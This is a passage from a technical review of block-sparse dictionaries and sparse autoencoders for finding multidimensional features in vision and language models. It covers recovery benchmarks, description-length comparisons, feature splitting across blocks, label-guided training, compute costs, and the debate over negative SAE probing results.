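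The loss follows from a simple probability model. Each block is off with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ². For a fixed dictionary D, the most probable coordinates z are those that minimize

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π) and V is the volume of the ball. Every active block costs λ, whatever its coordinates are. An ordinary SAE pays for each active latent instead, which rewards tiling.

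The ball is a simplification that makes every point of a plane equally likely, so the loss can't distinguish a ring from a filled disc. A block can locate the plane of a weekday circle, but the researcher still has to look for the circle in that plane. The derivation also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't show that training will find the right one.

### Three ways to select blocks

Finding the exact best set of blocks is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations. A block's norm is the length of its coordinate vector.

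| Variant | Encoder | Active blocks | Directions within a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Learned separately from the decoder | The k with the largest norms | Need not be perpendicular |
| Grassmannian | The decoder's transpose times a learned scale | The k with the largest norms | Perpendicular, each of length one |
| Group Lasso | Learned separately from the decoder | All whose norm exceeds a learned threshold | Need not be perpendicular |

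The Vanilla variant selects blocks as SASA does, but without SASA's nuclear-norm penalty. The Grassmannian variant has about half as many parameters because its encoder and decoder share weights. Group Lasso also shrinks the norm of each active block by its threshold, so a block with a norm of 5 and a threshold of 1 keeps its direction, but its norm falls to 4. Its loss penalizes the sum of the block norms, and the number of active blocks varies between inputs. Coordinates can be negative in all three variants.

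The published code differs from this description. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, report that the code's Group Lasso variant doesn't shrink the blocks that pass the threshold, and that its Grassmannian variant learns a separate scale for each block, whereas the original paper describes a single shared scale. Anyone who reuses the code will therefore train slightly different designs from the ones described.

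### Recovering 128 known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the variants on artificial activations much like those in Bhalla and colleagues' test, but with 128 shapes instead of 48. Half the shapes were line segments, and the rest were of the same seven curved kinds. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variation that block alone reconstructed. They gave the ordinary SAE as many latents per shape as the shape has dimensions.

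The comparison included two other designs with multidimensional units, both from 2026. Francel proposed SMixAE for language models, and Shafran and colleagues proposed a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA).

| Dictionary | Recovery (R²) | Recovery after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Known subspaces (upper limit) | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse variants | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | About 0.53 | – |
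| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

MFA did worse than the ordinary SAE, so using multidimensional units doesn't guarantee success. MFA models each activation as coming from only one of its components. When several components are plausible, it averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to one. Suppose two concepts contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). The closest a weighted average can get is (½, ½), which is missing half of each concept's contribution.

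To repair MFA, Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces, chose the few that best fitted each activation, and solved for their contributions together. Recovery rose to 0.88, so the subspaces were mostly good. They call this method a heuristic because it drops the assumption under which MFA was trained.

SMixAE has two problems. It passes its codes through a function that mostly suppresses negative values, which restricts each unit to part of its subspace. It also selects its strongest units across a whole batch, so the number of active units can vary between activations. Allowing signed codes and selecting units separately for each activation raised recovery to 0.85. The paper doesn't report how much each change helped.

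### Blocks against latents grouped after training

Limiting an SAE to as many latents as a shape has dimensions puts it at a disadvantage if it tiles the shape with many latents. Someone searching for the shape would group more of them. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made the comparison missing from the SASA experiments. They trained a Grassmannian dictionary and an SAE with the same number of parameters on similar artificial data, then grouped the SAE's latents by their firing statistics. They used two datasets, one where the shapes appeared independently and one where some tended to appear together.

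| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping latents recovers much of what single latents miss, but block-sparse dictionaries still do better, especially when shapes appear together. Grouping methods can merge two concepts because they often co-occur, which might also happen with weekdays and clock times in text.

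The size of the advantage is uncertain because scores for the Grassmannian variant vary widely. It recovered at least 0.93 in the original paper, 0.87 when Chang and Krutsylo reran the test with the published code, and 0.77 here. These scores differ by at least 0.16, which is more than the lead of 0.12 over the best grouping method on independent shapes. Fel and colleagues reported the best of many settings, while the other two studies fixed the block size at four and three.

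Jerpelea and Ananthram also report having tried to recover manifolds from SAEs trained on vision models, using correlations between latents and an analysis like the Ising method, "without great success". They give no numbers, but their experience suggests that grouping may not work easily on a real model.

### Counting the bits in a description

Real activations come without a list of the true manifolds. Fel and colleagues therefore asked how many bits it would take to transmit an activation to within a chosen error, on the principle that a better account of the data is a shorter one. For a dictionary with G blocks, of which k are active, the total is

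L = log₂(G choose k) + code + residual + dictionary

where "G choose k" is the number of possible sets of k blocks. The logarithm gives the cost of naming the active ones. An ordinary SAE is the case in which every block has one direction.

At the dictionary sizes in Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 comparison, specifying which 120 of 24,576 latents are active takes about 1,089 bits, while specifying which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 179. That is around nine bits per active latent or block, but each block covers six directions.

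The other terms depend on the tolerated error δ, which is a fraction of the activations' variance:

- The code term is the cost of the coordinates in the active blocks. A coordinate with variance v costs ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits. If v is 15 times δ, that makes 2 bits, so 120 such coordinates cost 240 bits in either dictionary.
- The residual term applies the same formula to what the dictionary leaves unexplained. If the leftover variance equals δ on every axis of a 768-dimensional activation, the cost is 768 × ½ = 384 bits.
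- The dictionary term spreads the cost of transmitting the decoder over the N tokens it serves. For blocks of b directions in d dimensions it is ½Gb(d − b) log₂(N)/N. With 300 million tokens, both dictionaries cost about 0.9 bits per token.

With these illustrative values, the totals are about 1,714 bits for the SAE and 804 for the blocks. The blocks would lose this advantage only if their larger reconstruction error added more than 910 bits.

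To choose the tolerance δ, Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations until its performance on visual tasks suffered. Classification and segmentation hardly changed until about 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation got worse after only about 10%. They then trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3. At the 20% tolerance, Grassmannian dictionaries with blocks of several directions gave shorter descriptions than those with single directions at every width and sparsity. They report that structured codes also did better at stricter tolerances, down to 1%.

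However, their main plot doesn't measure the saving in the worked example. It increases the block size while keeping the numbers of total and active blocks fixed, so the part of the description that names the active blocks stays the same length. Larger blocks shorten the description in this plot because they add directions and active coordinates, which leave less unexplained. A matched comparison would compare 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 active, with 32,768 single directions, with 64 active. Both are among the trained dictionaries, but they appear in separate panels.

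The count of bits needed to name the active latents also assumes that all sets of latents are equally likely. If two weekday latents usually fire together, a better code could use fewer bits for the pair than for two separate latents. Clustering relies on the same regularity, so the description lengths show that blocks have an advantage over ungrouped latents but don't show how blocks compare with clusters.

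### How large a block should be

For the Grassmannian variant, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. For the Vanilla variant, the best size was one to three. A block size of one is an ordinary dictionary of single directions, so grouping brought no benefit in some settings. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number. Their largest dictionaries also contained no blocks of more than four directions.

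A separate measurement seems to support a block size of about three. Even when blocks had 16 directions, their average stable rank, which gives weak dimensions very little weight, was near three. Effective rank gives weak dimensions more weight, and by that measure the Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used 60% to 66% of their 16 directions, or about ten. DINOv3's concepts may therefore have around three strong dimensions and several weaker ones. Small blocks are enough for researchers who want only the main shape of a concept, but capturing everything the model represents about it may require larger ones.

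### One block for curves of every orientation

InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curves, each over a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between these neurons but also divide the orientations among many units. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of 16 directions and found one block that stayed active through all 360°, so it can replace many orientation-specific latents.

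They then showed the model artificial curves at every orientation and split the block's response into repeating patterns. A pattern that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, while those that repeat twice and three times accounted for 18% and 12%. The pattern with two repeats is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which explains why some of the neurons respond to both.

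Any response can be broken into such patterns, so the ones that repeat more than once might have been noise. To test this, the researchers replaced everything except the single-repeat pattern with random noise of equal strength. Each higher pattern then accounted for only 0.04% of the variation, so the structure comes from the model.

This is a strong result for studying a manifold as a whole, because the extra patterns would be hard to see in a list of separate latents. But each pattern needs its own plane, so the first three take up six dimensions. A block of four directions, the largest size supported by the description lengths, could hold the first two patterns, or about 77% of what the larger block recovered, and the rest would have to go into another block.

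In DINOv3, the same group found a block that follows the brightness of a scene and another that follows its shadows. Both were active on all 12 rendered objects as the virtual sun moved, so they don't depend on one object's shape. The researchers found them by ranking blocks by how closely they varied with the renderer's lighting settings, so the researchers had to know in advance what to look for, as with SASA's time and geography blocks.

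### Features that split across blocks

A feature can end up split across blocks even when one block is large enough to hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian dictionaries on their artificial data, with 256 blocks of three directions for 128 shapes. This should have been an easy case, because no shape needed more than three dimensions and the number of active blocks matched the number of shapes present. Yet some shapes were split, almost always across exactly two blocks. Segments, spheres, helices and tori usually fitted in one block, while the remaining shapes, including circles, did so only in some runs.

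Every shape occupied a single block in at least one run, so it was possible to capture each one. Using 128 or 512 blocks didn't stop the splitting. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made the splitting much worse, and every shape split.

In the split, unlike in tiling, the two blocks tend to cover nearly perpendicular parts of the shape's subspace, as if one held the horizontal position on a circle and the other the vertical. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and saw both blocks start to specialize in the same shape at about the same time, become more alike, and then become less alike. They suggest that each block learns mainly from the examples on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

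The searcher therefore still has to work out which blocks belong together. Clustering by decoder direction can't group two perpendicular blocks. Joint firing might, since the paired blocks are active together more often than chance, though not very often. SASA's nuclear-norm penalty wouldn't prevent this kind of split, because the penalty is the same whether perpendicular parts share a block or not.

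The problem also appears in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks in dictionaries for DINOv3 and CLIP (a model trained on images with captions), where each block had three directions. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. The paper describes these experiments only briefly and gives no count.

The paper's remedy, Tournament Top-K, selects blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of one already selected. Each skip counts as a win for the selected block over the skipped one. If their overlap later becomes large, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the correlated shapes, this method raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. The paper reports no test of it on a real model.

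### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Chang and Krutsylo responded to the splitting by using labels. They trained Vanilla blocks on DINOv3 with 2,000 photographs in which people had outlined 75 kinds of object. The method has three steps:

1. For each kind of object, take the activations of image patches that the object mostly covers, and use their strongest directions as the starting point for one block. The other blocks start at random.
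2. Train the dictionary on reconstruction alone.
3. Choose blocks for each kind of object and continue training with two extra losses. One measures how well the chosen block reproduces the difference between the object's activations and the background's. The other rewards a block for being stronger on the object than elsewhere.

The table below covers dictionaries with 4,096 blocks of 12 directions each. Capture is the share of the difference between object and background that one block reconstructs. Patch AP measures how well a block's strength ranks object patches above other patches, where 100% is a perfect ranking.

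| Training | Capture | Patch AP | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| With starting directions from labels | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| With both extra losses, fixed weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Full method, adaptive weights | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Using labels doubled capture but lowered explained variance by about 3.4 percentage points. Most of the gain in capture came from the extra loss terms, while the starting directions mainly helped the blocks respond in the right place. Larger blocks alone barely improved capture. In smaller Vanilla dictionaries with equal training, capture was 22.5% with either eight or 12 directions per block.

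Much of the information missing from a single Vanilla block was in other blocks. In dictionaries with 1,024 blocks, one Vanilla block captured 23.3% of the contrast, while four Vanilla blocks chosen after training captured 44.9%. One guided block captured 42.5%, and four captured 52.1%. Grouping unguided blocks can therefore recover about as much object information as one guided block, without changing the training.

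Guided blocks also seemed easier to interpret. For dictionaries with only 75 blocks, AI reviewers compared pairs of image patches that strongly activated the same block. They found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for the full method and 59.9% for Vanilla blocks. No panel of people checked these ratings.

Some of the benefit extended to objects whose labels the training didn't use. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, one block detected 66.1% of the images containing such an object, compared with 57.2% for Vanilla. But these objects could appear in the training photographs, and the researchers used the objects' labels after training to choose the blocks.

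This method is limited for finding multidimensional features because researchers must know the concepts in advance. A group with labelled weekday sentences could guide a block towards weekdays, but it could also use the same sentences to find weekday latents in Gemma Scope. Capture doesn't test geometry either, because a block can separate dogs from their background without arranging the dogs in a meaningful order.

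### Whether the same blocks return with another seed

Neither these studies nor the SASA experiments measure whether blocks trained with different seeds span the same subspaces. Jerpelea and Ananthram come closest, with a comparison of two of their ten runs on artificial data. Most blocks in one run had a clear counterpart in the other that fired on the same examples, though the match was weaker for shapes that tend to split. But blocks that fire together can still span different subspaces, and artificial data in which shapes appear equally often are an easier test than a real model's activations.

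The results for guided blocks vary little between runs, partly because Chang and Krutsylo used the same starting directions for the labelled objects in every run. The low variation therefore isn't evidence of stability across seeds.

The missing test would be a simple comparison of the subspaces that two blocks span. If the rows of A and B are perpendicular unit directions spanning each block, ‖ABᵀ‖²/b is 1 when the blocks span the same b-dimensional subspace and 0 when their subspaces are perpendicular, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Random blocks of three directions in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.004 on average. Jerpelea and Ananthram already used a measure of this kind to follow split pairs within a run. Comparing individual directions would be misleading, because rotating the axes inside a block changes every direction but not the subspace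 or the reconstruction.

Until someone runs this test on a real model, we won't know whether blocks are more reproducible than the latents of ordinary SAEs. Blocks should probably be more stable, because different sets of latents can span the same plane. But some shapes occupied one block in some runs and two in others, which suggests that blocks won't always be more stable.

### What a block design fixes in advance

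Researchers can revise a cluster of SAE latents by adding or removing a few, but the designer of a block-sparse dictionary makes several of these grouping decisions before training and has to retrain to change them.

Block size has the largest effect on which features are found. A block that is too small splits a feature, as it would with the InceptionV1 curves. A block that is too large can combine unrelated features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in a single block of three directions. Because features differ in dimension, any one block size will be wrong for some of them.

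Mixing block sizes within a dictionary, the obvious solution, has not worked so far. Jerpelea and Ananthram combined blocks of one, two and three directions. The largest blocks tended to have the largest norms and took most of the features. When the researchers corrected for size, the smallest blocks took most of them instead. Two other selection rules also failed. The researchers calculated that a good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than the uniform dictionary, but training didn't reach it, apparently because features settle into blocks early and can't easily move.

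Choosing the number of active blocks also requires a guess about the data. In the artificial test, doubling the number from its correct value split every feature, and nobody knows the correct value for a real model. The choice matters for ordinary SAEs too, but released suites often include SAEs with several L0 values for the same layer. Anyone using block dictionaries would have to train a separate one for each value they wanted to try.

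Finally, each block spans a flat subspace through the origin, so a circle centred elsewhere needs a third direction. The weekday cone that Engels and colleagues described needs three directions for the same reason, and a dictionary of two-dimensional blocks would split it. A block also contains everything else the model represents in its subspace, so it can include activations far from the manifold.

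### What may not carry over to language

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language and video poorly if applied directly. They expect features that are hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time to need other kinds of unit. Weekdays, for example, belong to a wider family of time expressions, and a dictionary of equal, separate blocks has no natural way to represent both levels.

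The visual examples also suit blocks unusually well because orientation and brightness vary continuously. Tiling them with single latents always loses some detail, which may not be true of the days of the week.

The preferred block size of two to four comes from the last layer of one vision model and depends on an error tolerance that the researchers chose by testing visual tasks. Language models may need a much stricter tolerance. On GPT-2, even reconstructions that explained 98.8% of the variance slightly damaged the model's predictions. With a stricter tolerance, unexplained variance takes more bits to encode, which could change the best block size. Dalili and Mahdavi used blocks of six and eight directions for language models but didn't compare description lengths. Repeating the calculation at a few layers of Gemma or Llama, with the tolerance based on the model's predictions, would show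 whether small blocks are also the right choice for text.

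## The compute bill and the options between reusing a dictionary and training a new one

The public suites took a lot of compute to train because they cover every layer of several models. A group looking for multidimensional features can start with a dictionary at one layer. Most of the compute then usually goes into running the language model to produce activations rather than training the dictionary.

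### The arithmetic for one layer

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. A dictionary with m directions of length d has dm weights in its encoder and another dm in its decoder, so reconstructing one activation takes about 4dm operations. Computing the weight updates takes about 8dm more, so a training step takes about 12dm operations per token. This is an upper estimate, because efficient code can skip most of the decoder's work when few latents are active.

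| Model | Width (m) | Forward pass, billions of operations | Dictionary step, billions of operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (d = 4,096) | 24,576 | 14.5 | 1.2 | 12 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,768 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 9 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 65,536 | 14.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 262,144 | 14.5 | 12.9 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) | 16,384 | 5.2 | 0.45 | 11 to 1 |
| GPT-2 small (d = 768) | 24,576 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.1 to 1 |

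Training a dictionary takes little compute compared with running the model only if the dictionary is narrow and the model is large. On GPT-2 small, training even a fairly narrow dictionary takes about as much compute as generating the activations it is trained on.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured a more lopsided ratio for SASA, their block dictionary. Producing layer 8 activations for a million tokens with Mistral 7B took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them, averaged over 20 runs. The paper doesn't give the width of the dictionary it timed, but the formula predicts a ratio of 9 to 1 for their main Mistral dictionary, which has 32,768 directions. Each training run used one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The measured ratio could be higher than predicted because sparsity allows shortcuts, or because a GPU handles the dictionary's large matrix multiplications more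 efficiently than it runs the language model. The 25 to 1 ratio comes from one implementation and may not hold for others.

The measurement also used a full forward pass. Layer 8 activations depend only on the first eight of Mistral's 32 layers, so stopping the model there takes about a quarter of the compute. This lowers the ratio from 25:1 to about 6:1 and cuts total compute by more than two-thirds.

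Engels and colleagues' run times provide another check on the formula. They spent 60 hours saving Mistral activations and 36 hours training, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The formula gives 1.5 to 1 for one full pass and three dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The ratios may be close partly by luck, since saving and training may have run on different hardware.

Running 500 million tokens through Mistral and training a 32,768-wide dictionary on the activations takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 18 hours, or six if the forward pass stops at layer 8. At ordinary rental prices, that costs tens of dollars. Real code is often slower, and a first attempt rarely works, but most academic groups can afford the compute for one layer of a 7B model.

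### Six dictionaries for little more than the price of one

Several dictionaries can train at the same time on one stream of activations, so the model has to produce them only once. If producing the activations takes 25 units of compute and training a dictionary takes one, then one dictionary takes 26 units in total and six take 31, which is 19% more. At the 9 to 1 ratio of activation compute to training compute that the formula predicts, six take 50% more than one. At a width of 262,144, six take 3.4 times as much as one, so training extra dictionaries no longer adds little compute when they are very wide.

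Six dictionaries are enough for three seeds of a block dictionary and three of an ordinary SAE, all trained on the same text in the same order. These runs would show whether the same subspaces appear with another seed, and whether a circle is missing from a public suite because of the suite's text or its single-direction latents. The published comparisons leave both questions open. Once a group has generated the activations, training only one dictionary saves very little compute.

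Memory is a tighter limit than time. A 32,768-wide dictionary for Mistral has 268 million weights. Training takes 16 bytes per weight, including the optimizer's running averages, so each dictionary needs about 4.3 GB. Six need about 26 GB and fit on an 80 GB GPU beside the language model. At a width of 262,144, each dictionary needs about 34 GB.

The same reasoning applies to a group that doesn't know which layer to search. One full pass produces activations for all 32 layers of Mistral. At the 25 to 1 ratio, training a narrow dictionary at every layer would take 57 units of compute, a little over twice as much as one dictionary at one layer, though the 32 dictionaries would need more than one GPU.

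### What reuse costs

Clustering a released SAE's features by decoder direction takes almost no compute. Comparing every pair of directions in a 65,536-wide dictionary for Mistral takes about as many operations as running the model on 2,400 tokens, or a few pages of text.

Grouping latents by joint firing requires forward passes, and rarer latents require more of them. Suppose two weekday latents each fire on one token in 10,000. A run of 100 million tokens contains about 10,000 firings of each, which is plenty to detect that they fire together, and takes about a fifth of the compute needed to train SASA from scratch. But if the SAE has shattered the circle, showing that latents this rare fire together less often than chance predicts would take several hundred million tokens, about as many as SASA's training run used. Text chosen to contain many dates would greatly reduce that number, but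 would require deciding in advance what to look for.

Someone then has to inspect the clusters that either kind of grouping produces. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,500 by hand, which would take a full working week at a minute each.

### Tuning, storage and labels

Training a new dictionary requires work that has already been done for a released one, such as finding good settings. Dalili and Mahdavi set the strength of SASA's nuclear-norm penalty to 0.5 in their GPT-2 comparison and to 300 in a test on artificial data, so there is no default value to copy. Ordinary SAEs can need tuning too. Leask and colleagues note that reaching a chosen sparsity with JumpReLU can take a compute-heavy search, which TopK avoids.

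Settings tried at the same time can share one stream of activations, but any chosen after seeing earlier results need the activations again, either from disk or from a second run of the model. Storing 500 million Mistral activations at 16 bits per number takes about 4.1 TB per layer, which is manageable for one layer.

Labelling an SAE's latents can cost more than training it. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, cite estimates that describing the latents can cost thousands of dollars even with automated methods. The public suites already include many of these descriptions. A group looking for multidimensional features can avoid most of this cost by labelling only promising clusters or blocks.

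Using blocks may also leave researchers fewer units to examine. When Dalili and Mahdavi selected units that respond to month names in Mistral, they found eight SASA blocks and 77 latents from the public SAE. The two blocks that contributed most to the representation of months supplied 67% of the eight blocks' total strength on month names, while 12 of the 77 latents supplied only 28% of the latents' total.

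### Fine-tuning a released SAE

A group whose model differs slightly from one with a public suite of SAEs can continue training the public SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted SAEs that represent conversations better than the original Gemma Scope ones, which were not trained on the chat model's replies. They compared fine-tuning the existing SAEs on such replies with training new ones from scratch on chat data alone. The two methods produced latents that were about equally good for detecting harmful requests, so the researchers recommend fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

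They also tried resetting some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the old latents would not change enough to represent anything new. This made no clear difference to detection and seemed to make the latents harder to interpret. The fine-tuning was short, so the reset latents may have needed more training.

Sometimes even fine-tuning is unnecessary. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Inserting their reconstructions added 0.886 to the prediction loss, compared with 0.863 in the base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise applied an SAE for the base version of GPT-4o to conversations with post-trained versions. That SAE was much larger, with 2.1 million latents, and trained on 136 billion tokens, an amount of compute that is easier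 to justify when one dictionary serves many versions.

A short final phase of training can also change what a dictionary preserves. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues for adding a loss that compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, but only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. This loss requires running and backpropagating through the rest of the language model, which might triple the model's compute per token. Doing so for 5% of the tokens would add about 10% to the compute used by the language model. This could help a group that wants to preserve the parts of a manifold the model uses.

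None of these methods changes the dictionary's unit, so a fine-tuned SAE can still split a circle across several latents. A research group could try starting a block dictionary from clusters of released latents, much as Chang and Krutsylo started their blocks from labelled objects. That might shorten training, but the blocks would inherit any errors in the clustering.

### Training a second dictionary on the first

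Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE trains on a released dictionary's decoder directions, so it needs no text or language model. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE for 2,000 passes. By the arithmetic above, this took about 1% of the compute needed to collect activations for the original SAE and train it.

The meta-SAE reconstructs each latent's direction from about four meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

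A searcher could also use a meta-SAE to form clusters by grouping latents that share a meta-latent. Seven weekday latents would probably share one for "weekday", even if they point in fairly different directions. But a meta-latent is a single direction, so a meta-SAE can identify the group without finding the plane its members lie in. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include the differences between days that form the circle. The searcher would still need the original latents to plot the circle.

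Peng and colleagues ran PCA on the latents' activations. These activations also show which latents are strongly active together, but collecting them requires running the model on text.

Leask and colleagues describe another option, stitching, which combines dictionaries without new training. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one if nothing in the smaller one points in a similar direction. Where latents in the two SAEs do point in similar directions, they swap them in groups. In their GPT-2 experiments, both steps improved reconstruction on average. A team that has trained a small SAE on text full of dates could therefore try adding its new latents to a public dictionary. The right threshold for similarity varies, though. Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

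### One dictionary for several layers

Ghilardi and colleagues reduce the number of dictionaries by training one SAE on several neighbouring layers. They first measure the average angle between different layers' activations on 10 million tokens, then group the most similar layers. During training, each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. If the activations take A compute and training one SAE takes T, covering L layers with G shared SAEs takes A + GT, compared with A + LT for one SAE per layer.

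Sharing SAEs between layers cut training compute by up to half on three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. It also worked better than training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same compute. On Pythia 1B, reconstructions from the shared SAEs raised the prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller SAEs.

The method saves no compute for a single layer. It saves less than half on a large model because A is large and does not shrink. At a ratio of 25 to 1, halving the number of dictionaries for Mistral's 32 layers lowers the total compute from 57 units to 41, a 28% reduction. The method may be more useful to a searcher because a cluster keeps the same latent numbers across a group of layers, but this works only if the concept occupies nearly the same plane in each layer. It is encouraging that the weekday plane Engels and colleagues took from layer 8 of Mistral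 still worked at layer 6. However, Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on ordinary TopK SAEs, not on blocks.

### Small dictionaries for a chosen domain

Another way to reduce compute is to train on a narrow set of activations. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) set out to list the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence of the models' reasoning and trained TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents. An SAE this small has to represent the main ways in which the sentences differ, and Venhoff and colleagues describe it as effectively a subspace clustering method.

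The small dictionaries were also much more reproducible. When a 15-latent SAE was trained on a 7B model with five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents matched across runs by Paulo and Belrose's method, compared with about 30% for the large SAE on Llama 3 8B. For 14 of the 15 categories, the automatic label matched one written by a person.

Researchers could do something similar with activations from sentences about time. Training the dictionary would take very little compute, so they could repeat it with dozens of seeds. They would only have to guess a domain, and could still find features they didn't expect within it. However, the broad categories of reasoning are an easier target than positions on a circle. An SAE with seven latents could reproducibly give each weekday its own latent and still break up the circle. Small blocks or plain PCA would be better suited to finding the circle.

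### When the concept is already known

If a group already knows which concept it wants to study, it can write prompts and run PCA on the raw activations, without a dictionary. A few hundred prompts of 20 tokens each come to fewer than 10,000 tokens, about 1/50,000 of the tokens used to train SASA.

Dalili and Mahdavi used this method to motivate SASA. They subtracted each sentence's average activation to remove the effect of its wording, then ran PCA on labelled tokens in Mistral's layer 8 and found rings for days and months. Moving activations around the rings changed the model's calendar predictions. They found a curve for age the same way, and moving activations along it made the model favour "senior" over "child".

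The result depends on how well the prompts isolate the concept. Explaining 90% of the variance took 14 components on GPT-2 prompts containing time expressions and 33 on geographical prompts. Most of those dimensions can't belong to a single circle. A fit to a few prompts can also be fragile. The circle that Engels and colleagues fitted to labelled prompts alone at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6. Also running the labelled prompts through a released SAE takes little extra compute and gives a second estimate of the plane.

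Applying PCA locally can also make it unsupervised. Dalili and Mahdavi divided 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters, ran PCA within each, and kept 16 dimensions per cluster. They reconstructed new activations using up to 16 of these subspaces. The reconstructions explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PCA with 256 dimensions. The method needs very little data, but SAEs explain far more of the variance on this model.

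### The case against spending heavily on either route

Smith and colleagues had fine-tuned their SAEs to test whether SAEs help with a task that matters in practice. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

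A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both sets. Detectors using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and the team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on them. It still recommended some projects, such as finding ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

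In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on other probing tasks. Even where SAEs looked promising, as in spotting faulty datasets, simple methods achieved similar results. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. The same concern applies to structured dictionaries, since much of the evidence for them is based on reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) responds to the negative results by comparing SAEs with random baselines. A cluster search could also include such baselines with little extra compute.

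Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments test the wrong thing. Even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not produce detectors that generalise better, because a detector that uses few concepts will not necessarily beat one that uses many. He accepted other criticisms of SAEs, such as poor reconstruction. Another commenter noted that the task starts with a human concept and labelled examples, which is ideal for a linear probe. The model's concept might differ slightly from the human one, and an SAE that found the model's version would score lower as a result.

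One of the report's authors replied that the change of direction rested on several failed applications and on known faults such as absorption, and that most of the good uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Searching for unknown multidimensional features is that kind of use. The negative results are therefore a stronger argument against training a dictionary to study weekdays, for which labelled prompts are enough, than against using one to look for structure nobody has thought of. Even for discovery, another reply compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and questioned whether they justify their large up-front cost. A released suite removes most of that cost, and the arithmetic for one layer suggests that a new narrow dictionary needn't be expensive either.

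Smith and colleagues' report introduced the kind of penalty on very frequent latents that Gemma Scope 2 later used. In the discussion, a commenter asked whether those latents might be the axes of common multidimensional features, in which case removing them would improve interpretability scores but leave a dictionary that represents the model less well. A coauthor agreed that this was quite plausible. For features active on most tokens, a new dictionary trained without the penalty may be worth the compute.

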